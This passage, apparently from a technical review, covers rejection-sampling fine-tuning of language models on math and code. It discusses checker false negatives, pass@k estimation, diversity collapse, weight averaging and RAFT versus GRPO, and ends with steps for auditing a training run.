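Chandra and colleagues also argue that solutions close to the student's own style are easier to learn from. Human-written solutions have a much higher starting loss, and having Gemma-2-27B paraphrase them raised accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B. Setlur and colleagues similarly found that, with one solution per question, a student learned more from its own correct solutions than from those of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

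Style can explain why training on model-written solutions works better than training on human-written ones, but it doesn't explain when wrong solutions are safe to keep. The absurd solutions match the student model's style almost as well as the correct ones, yet training on them alone gave a score of 8%. GLM-4.6 had the largest drop even though it trained on its own attempts, which should be close to its style.

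Student size does not fit the pattern well either. On MATH, correct solutions beat wrong ones by four points for Gemma-2-2B and by two for Gemma-2-9B. On Countdown, the advantage was 16 to 20 points for all three students. The smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained nothing from training on wrong solutions on MATH, where it already solved 53% of the problems. On Countdown, it solved 9% with worked examples in the prompt, and training on wrong solutions raised that to 18%.

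A better explanation is that rejected solutions help to the extent that they teach the student something new. Slinko and colleagues' student solved only 7% of its tasks, so even failed runs by a stronger model showed it how to search a code repository, edit files and run tests. GLM-4.6 already knew how to do this, so its own failures added mostly mistakes. *Shape of Thought* shows the same contrast. Gemma-2-2B scored 19% on MATH after training on wrong solutions by Gemma-2-27B, but 15% after training on its own wrong solutions, below the 17% it reached with examples in the prompt and no training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 23% and 20%.

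The experiment by Gurung and colleagues fits this explanation too, since their model learned more from failed programs with varied plans than from correct programs produced by ordinary sampling. The model came up with the plans itself, but it would seldom have tried them unprompted. These comparisons differ in task, data size and training method, so the explanation still needs a direct test, such as giving equally flawed solutions to students of different ability.

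This is a reason to keep the filter when the samples come from the model being trained, as in most RFT. The case for training on whole failed attempts is stronger when they come from a better teacher model.

### Correct solutions among the rejected ones

Some rejected solutions may be useful simply because they are correct. If a question has pass rate p and the checker rejects a share m of correct solutions, the share of rejected solutions that are correct is

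p · m / (p · m + 1 − p).

When m is 7%, this share is 39% at a pass rate of 90%, 6.5% at 50% and 0.8% at 10%. So when the sampler is strong, many of the rejected solutions are correct even if the checker makes few mistakes. On hard questions the share is usually small, unless the checker cannot parse the answer at all.

False negatives probably explain little of the results in *Shape of Thought*. The manual check covered 20 solutions with wrong answers, 10 from a Gemma model and 10 from a Qwen model, and found an error in all 20. On Countdown, the checker only has to evaluate an arithmetic expression, so it should make very few mistakes. In Xu and colleagues' data, however, more than a third of the rejected answers were correct, so the rejected answers would make poor examples of errors.

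The harm from a false negative, a correct solution that the filter rejected, depends on the method. It does the least harm in step masking, because a critic that finds no errors leaves the whole solution in the training signal. It also does little harm in Reflective Recovery, because the rejected solution supplies a sound first half and the method trains only on endings that the checker accepts.

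TrajFusion could train a model to treat correct work as wrong. If a model usually writes 0.375 and the checker accepts only 3/8, then 0.375 is the most common "wrong" answer and the first candidate for inclusion. The training example would contain a correct solution, a statement that it is mistaken, and a replacement that reaches the same value. Training on Setlur et al.'s pairs would make the correct solution less likely. Nearly every completion sampled from that solution's steps would also fail the check, so the method might identify the first step as the error.

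A developer who plans to use rejected solutions as examples of errors should recheck them first and move any that pass into the accepted set.

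## Fine-tuning and testing for lost solutions

Fine-tuning can reduce the number of questions a model is able to solve, even when the training data contain the right questions and methods in the right proportions. In 2025 experiments, first-attempt accuracy kept rising during training, but the share of questions solved within many attempts peaked early and then fell. In small models, averaging the weights from early and late in training reversed most of this decline.

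### The pass@k estimator

The obvious way to measure pass@8 is to draw eight samples per question and count the questions with a success, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw n samples, where n is larger than k, and average over every possible choice of k of them. If c of the n samples are correct, the estimate for one question is

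pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of choices that contain no correct sample. The score for a test is the average over its questions.

If one of ten samples is correct, half of all choices of five samples include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.50. Putting the measured pass rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 0.41. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the pass@k estimator assumes independent samples and needs the number of samples, n, to be reasonably large relative to k. When n equals k, the estimate for a question can only be 0 or 1. Chen, Tworek and colleagues used 200 samples for values of k up to 100.

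Pass@1 and pass@k can rank two models differently. The table compares two models on a test with two questions.

| | Pass rate, question 1 | Pass rate, question 2 | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even model | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| Uneven model | 100% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The uneven model is better for a user who sees one answer, but the even model is better for a developer who can check eight answers and for generating samples for another round of RFT, because it will almost always produce solutions to both questions.

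### Overconfidence

Fine-tuning tends to make pass rates more uneven. The simplest case is a classifier that turns a score s into a probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)) of giving the right answer. Once it gets every training example right, it can still lower its training loss by multiplying all its scores by a number greater than 1. On new questions, the same multiplication makes it more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

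If a classifier has a score of 1 on three test questions and −1 on a fourth, it answers each of the first three correctly 73% of the time and the fourth 27% of the time. Multiplying the scores by five changes these rates to 99.3% and 0.7%, which raises pass@1 from 62% to 75% but lowers pass@8 from 98% to 76%. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier that behaved this way, and they think a similar effect is likely in large reasoning models.

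RFT can have the same problem because, as Kruszewski and colleagues note, it trains repeatedly on a limited pool of solutions, which the model can overfit. The model can lower its loss by moving probability to those exact texts and away from every other correct solution, including ones the sampler missed.

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) observed the effect on data with no imbalance between questions. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems, each with one reference solution, and tested it on 500 others. They trained one version to give only the answer and another to write out the reasoning first.

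| Training text | Passes over the data | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 4.4% | – | 65.2% |
| Answer only | 4 | 7.4% | – | 44.5% |
| Reasoning and answer | 1 | 4.3% | 51.2% | – |
| Reasoning and answer | 3 | 9.0% | 61.7% | – |
| Reasoning and answer | 5 | 9.9% | 60.9% | – |

Without reasoning, the model lost almost a third of its pass@256. With reasoning, pass@64 rose and then levelled off. The small drop at the end is within the margin of error. The last three rows are the better guide to RFT, which usually trains on written reasoning.

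In the answer-only version, the difficulty of the problems also mattered. Late in the first pass, further training on the easiest problems made pass@256 worse. This is another reason to limit how many solutions to easy problems go into the training data.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ), where p is the model's probability of reaching the correct answer. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds. It multiplies the ordinary loss's gradient for each example by a factor that shrinks as p grows. For N = 64, the factor is 0.97 when p is 0.1% and less than 0.01 when p is 10%, so questions that the model can already solve in 64 attempts have almost no effect on training. After five passes over the data with reasoning, this loss gave a higher pass@64 than the ordinary loss (64.3% compared with 60.9%) but a lower pass@1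 (7.8% compared with 9.9%). An RFT developer already has an estimate of p from the filter's acceptance rate, though it goes out of date as the model trains.

Training on one question can also make correct solutions to another less likely, because both depend on the same parameters. For a small update, the change in a solution's log probability is proportional to the dot product of its gradient and the gradient of the solution being trained on. If the dot product is negative, learning one solution lowers the probability of the other. Nguyen and colleagues tracked a fixed set of correct solutions from the original model during RL and found that they became less likely as training went on. Larger drops in their probability were associated with larger drops in pass@128. RFT partly protects the solutions in its training set, since it trains on them directly, but it doesn't protect correct solutions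 that the filter rejected or the sampler missed.

### How diversity collapses during training

Dang and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten passes over 30,000 reworded questions from GSM8K or MATH. At each stage they sampled 100 solutions to every test question at a temperature of 0.8. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@4 and pass@32 tended to peak much earlier and then decline.

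They checked whether the solutions had become more alike by measuring three things for Gemma on GSM8K:

- the number of different final answers;
- the number of different sequences of arithmetic operations;
- the similarity of the solutions' meanings, according to a text-embedding model.

Diversity fell steadily on all three measures. The model was converging on a single reasoning path for each question, which is the diversity collapse that pass@k can reveal. The second measure resembles Yuan and colleagues' lists of equations and overcounts methods in the same way.

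At the same time, the pass rates moved towards 0% and 100%. If a model almost always gives the same answer to a question, it is almost always right or almost always wrong. Dang and colleagues express the cost of this as a bound:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − (m² + v)^(k/2),

where m is the average error rate and v is the variance of the pass rate across questions. More variance lowers the bound even if average accuracy stays the same. For the even model in the table above, the bound is 0.996, which is exact. For the uneven model, it is 0.97, well above the true value of 0.78, so the bound explains the direction of the effect but does not predict its size.

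The decline was milder in a larger model with more varied data. An appendix to *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* describes training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes on 114,000 mathematics, science and programming solutions by DeepSeek-R1. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, pass@32 did not fall, but its growth slowed while pass@1 kept rising steadily. The model also gave fewer different answers as training progressed. Ten passes over questions from a single source may therefore be close to a worst case.

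All of these were ordinary fine-tuning runs on other models' solutions. The last step of RFT uses the same loss, but a model already assigns higher probability to its own solutions, so training on them changes it less, and the size of the effect may differ.

### Averaging early and late weights

Stopping early preserves pass@k but gives up some accuracy. Dang and colleagues found a way to keep most of both. They saved the model after the first pass over the data, continued training, and then averaged each weight of the two versions:

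w = δ · w_early + (1 − δ) · w_late.

They mostly used δ = ½. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the late version and a higher pass@k than the early one, and both of its scores kept rising as the late version trained for longer. Other researchers had developed this technique, called WiSE-FT, to make fine-tuned models perform better on unfamiliar data. It needs a saved copy of the early weights but no further training.

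The gain carried over to practical uses of the model. When a reward model or a majority vote chose among several solutions to MATH problems, the averaged version of Gemma scored 5 to 7 points higher than the late version. RL from the averaged weights also reached higher accuracy with less data than RL from either the early or late weights.

Raising the sampling temperature was a weaker remedy. It increased pass@k but lowered the accuracy of each attempt, and it did not bring pass@k up to the level of the final averaged model at any stage of ordinary fine-tuning. Other ways of choosing tokens also helped very little. For one of the small models, the best pass@8 on GSM8K was about 0.76 with all the usual sampling methods. A hypothetical sampler that tried the model's eight most probable answers once each would have reached 0.90. The model could still produce many of the missing answers, but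 its attempts kept repeating the same few.

The paper's explanation is that averaging reduces both the average error and the variation between questions. Why it does so for reasoning models is still unclear, and the paper leaves tests on larger models to later work. Averaging takes little enough compute to try after any RFT run, measuring both pass@1 and pass@k at several values of δ.

A later RL stage is unlikely to restore lost solutions. In *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, a workshop version of the work, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) report that pass@k did not recover with RL or self-improvement. They also analyse a simplified case with several equally good choices and one bad one. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, both REINFORCE and GRPO eventually settle on a single good choice, much as in Pólya's urn. With the penalty, if REINFORCE converges,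 the good choices keep the proportions they had in the starting model. A path that RFT has made rare therefore stays rare at best.

### Training toward the filtered distribution

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filtered distribution q as the target but train the model to match it using the α-divergence, a family of measures. At α = 0, this is the KL divergence that penalises leaving out correct solutions, and as α approaches 1, it becomes the KL divergence that mainly penalises wrong ones.

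Their method, α-DPG, draws new samples from the current model at each step. Every sample gets a reward of

(q/p)^(1−α) − 1,

where p is its probability under the current model. The reward has an upper limit of 10, because rare solutions can otherwise make training unstable. The method then subtracts the average reward for the question.

Suppose training has cut the first-box path of the pencil problem to 1% of the model's solutions, while multiplying and subtracting has reached 94%. The targets are 4.4% and 95.6%. Treating each path as a single solution gives these rewards:

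| Solution | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First box | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.001 |
| Multiply and subtract | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With α near 1, all correct solutions get nearly the same reward, as in plain RL. With a low α, a path that has become too rare gets a much larger reward and can recover. But the model must still sample it, and a path with a 1% chance per sample appears in only about 4% of groups of four samples.

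The researchers tested the method on proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They started with a 7-billion-parameter prover from DeepSeek, trained it on about 10,000 theorems, and then sampled 256 proofs for each of 200 test theorems.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a strong penalty for leaving the original model | 60.7% | 87.0% |
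| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO proved 11 fewer theorems than the original model, which proved 173, while α = 0.25 proved four more. The gain of four could be chance, especially since n equals k here, so each theorem counts as either solved or unsolved. The broad trade-off between pass@1 and the number of theorems proved is more convincing, because it appears across many settings of α. A developer might prefer α = 0.9, which raised pass@1 by almost 12 points but lost one theorem.

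The proofs also became less varied under GRPO. The entropy of the earlier results that each proof relied on was 4.14 for the original model, 3.87 with α = 0.25 and 2.60 with GRPO. On one theorem, the GRPO model wrote 16 identical proofs.

Ordinary RFT was not tested. The closest method tested was α = 0, which becomes RFT if every sample comes from the original model and the pool of samples is fixed. The result for α = 0 suggests that training toward the filtered distribution does not in itself reduce coverage, so when RFT narrows a model, the fixed pool and the model's fit to it are more likely causes. Drawing more samples and making fewer passes over them would bring RFT closer to the tested method. But the evidence comes from one model and one task.

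### RAFT compared with GRPO

RFT never trains on wrong solutions. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of leaving them out. They compared RL methods with RAFT, which in their version repeatedly samples four solutions to each of 1,024 problems and trains the current model on the correct ones. They also tested RAFT++, a variant that reweights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time, and stops raising a token's probability once that ratio exceeds 1.2.

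The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| REINFORCE without all-correct and all-wrong groups | 56.4% | 28.5% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models, so training on correct solutions alone reduces accuracy only slightly. RAFT++ also learned faster at first, but its output entropy fell much more quickly than GRPO's. After about 100 iterations its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the low-entropy model no longer produced enough different reasoning paths.

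A further test supports this. With a limit of 1.2, a token's probability can rise only from 1% to about 1.2% in one batch, which holds back unusual steps. Raising the limit to 1.28 kept the entropy of the Llama model more stable and improved RAFT++ in the later stages. The paper does not show how many solutions the model lost, because it does not report pass@k and entropy measures all uncertainty about the next token, including uncertainty about wording.

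The last row of the table comes from an experiment on which groups of samples to use. The experiment used a version of REINFORCE that scores a correct solution as +1 and a wrong one as −1. Dropping the questions on which all four samples were wrong gave by far the largest improvement. Dropping only those on which all four were correct did little for accuracy, but dropping both kinds made entropy more stable. GRPO's relative scores exclude both kinds automatically, which seems to explain most of its advantage over REINFORCE.

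RFT already discards all-wrong groups, so it can't get the large improvement that comes from removing them. A developer can still drop all-correct groups, but the fall in GSM8K accuracy that Tong and colleagues saw suggests that removing them completely is risky. Keeping one or two solutions to each easy question is a safer way to get some of the same benefit.

### Useful methods and lucky guesses

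Researchers disagree about what a high pass@k means. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) treats pass@k as a direct test of whether a correct reasoning path exists in the model's distribution. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) warns that lucky guesses can inflate pass@k when k is large, because a problem counts as solved if one of the k samples has the correct answer, and mathematics tests rarely assess the reasoning.

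The risk that a correct answer is just a lucky guess depends on the kind of answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would find the answer to 23% of such problems in 256 attempts and 64% in 1,024, and a model guesses better than that. Chen, Raventós and colleagues trained a model to give only answers, without reasoning. After one pass over the data, it solved 82.5% of the test problems within about 4,000 attempts, although only 4.4% of its attempts were right. Much of its later decline in pass@256 was probably a loss of guesses rather than methods.

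*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k. It uses the same estimator but counts only samples in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Suppose four of 64 samples reach the right answer, but only one uses valid reasoning. Pass@16 is then 69%, while CoT-Pass@16 is 25%.

Language models may be poor judges of reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of solutions and found that the judges' acceptance rates barely changed. With two of the judges, acceptance fell sharply when the final answer was wrong, but it rose again when the same wrong answer ran consistently through the reasoning. These judges were mostly checking whether the solution was internally consistent. In another test, a larger token limit raised Pass@64 by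 more than 50 points while the gap between Pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 stayed at zero. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound unless the developer has first tested the judge on corrupted solutions.

The evidence is strongest where a program checks the whole solution. An accepted Lean proof is valid, so the model really had proved the theorems it lost during GRPO training. Good test cases give similar but weaker assurance for code.

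Pass@k can also miss a lost method because, as *LUMOS* (2026) notes, it does not account for the diversity of correct solutions. If a model loses the first-box path but still multiplies and subtracts correctly in 86% of samples, pass@8 on the pencil problem remains almost exactly 1. The loss would appear only on a question that needs the lost method. Pass@k is therefore most informative on questions that the model rarely solves, and an audit also has to count methods.

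### Auditing a run

An audit can find the stage at which a run loses solutions. The order of its steps matters because each step narrows down what is left to explain.

The developer should first keep every rejected sample, along with its extracted answer, the rule that rejected it, its length and whether it hit the token limit. Storage costs little compared with sampling. If many rejections come from the token limit, the developer should sample those questions again with a higher limit before going further. If one format rule causes a large share of the rejections, it deserves extra attention later.

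The second step is to tabulate acceptance by question and by method. If a question has no accepted solution and its rejected answers vary widely, it is probably hard and needs more samples or a hint. If nearly all the rejected answers to such a question are the same, a person should check the reference answer and the checker before any more sampling.

For methods, suppose that a developer draws 1,000 solutions to the pencil problem, using the checker that rejects "28 pencils".

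| Method | Samples | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply and subtract | 920 | 860 | 93% |
| First box | 80 | 20 | 25% |

The gap shows that something is wrong with the first-box solutions or the filter, but the table doesn't show which. A language model can sort the solutions by method, as long as a person checks a sample of its labels.

The third step, rereading a random batch of rejections by hand, settles that question. In this example, the checker rejected 60 first-box solutions, and a reader would find that 20 of them are correct but end in "28 pencils", so the checker needs a better rule for units. If the solutions had been correct apart from a mistake that was later fixed in the text, the developer could mask the mistake and keep the method in the data. If all 60 had been wrong, the filter would be working properly, and the developer could only get more correct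 first-box solutions by sampling more attempts or repairing the failed ones.

A batch of 200 rejected solutions is enough for a rough estimate. If 14 of them are correct, the true share is probably between 4% and 11%. A random batch will come mostly from the questions with the most failures, so the developer should draw separate batches for rare methods and for questions with no accepted solution. Mixing in some unmarked accepted solutions keeps the reader from expecting a fault in every text. It also shows how many accepted solutions have invalid reasoning. If that share is high on hard questions, the developer should add a check of the reasoning before drawing more samples.

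The fourth step is to compare each method's share of the filtered data with its share of all correct solutions, including those recovered by rereading. In the example, the first-box path made up 40 of 900 correct solutions before filtering and 20 of 880 afterwards, so its share roughly halved. A consistent drop like this points to a rule, ranking or critic that selects against the method. The developer should repair or loosen it, or choose at random among correct solutions.

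Each question's share of the training data will follow its pass rate even with a perfect filter, so uneven shares don't by themselves show that the filter is faulty. If easy questions dominate, the remedy is a target or cap for the number of solutions per question. If correct solutions are much shorter after filtering than before, the likely cause is a length rule or a check that rejects a solution for any single slip.

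The fifth step is to test pass@k before and after fine-tuning on questions that the original model rarely solves and that are not in the training data. The developer should choose these questions with one batch of samples and then measure the original model again with a new batch. Reusing the first batch would underestimate the original model's score, because the selection favours questions on which it scored low by chance. A question with a pass rate of 1% has a pass@64 of 47%, so k = 64 leaves room for both gains and losses. Drawing 256 samples per question gives a steadier estimate of pass@64 than drawing 64.

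Temperature can distort the comparison. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A fine-tuned model is often more confident than the original, so each model should be tested at several temperatures and compared by its best score.

| Result after fine-tuning | Change to make |
|---|---|
| pass@1 and pass@k both rise | None, if a reading of the new successes finds valid reasoning |
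| pass@1 rises, pass@k falls, and the fourth step found skewed data | Correct the sampling or the filter first |
| pass@1 rises, pass@k falls, and the data were balanced | Make fewer passes, or average early and late weights |
| pass@k rises, but mostly through invalid reasoning | Check the reasoning more strictly, and cap the samples on questions with easily guessed answers |
| pass@k is steady, but fewer methods appear | Add solutions that use the missing methods, and test questions that need them |

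When the result is unclear, the developer can run one more check on the saved samples without generating new ones. The developer can set aside some correct solutions that use unusual methods, leave their questions out of training, and compare the solutions' log probability under the model before and after fine-tuning, much as Nguyen and colleagues did. If the log probability falls for the unusual solutions but not for common ones of similar length and style, the model is losing the unusual methods, even if it still solves the questions.
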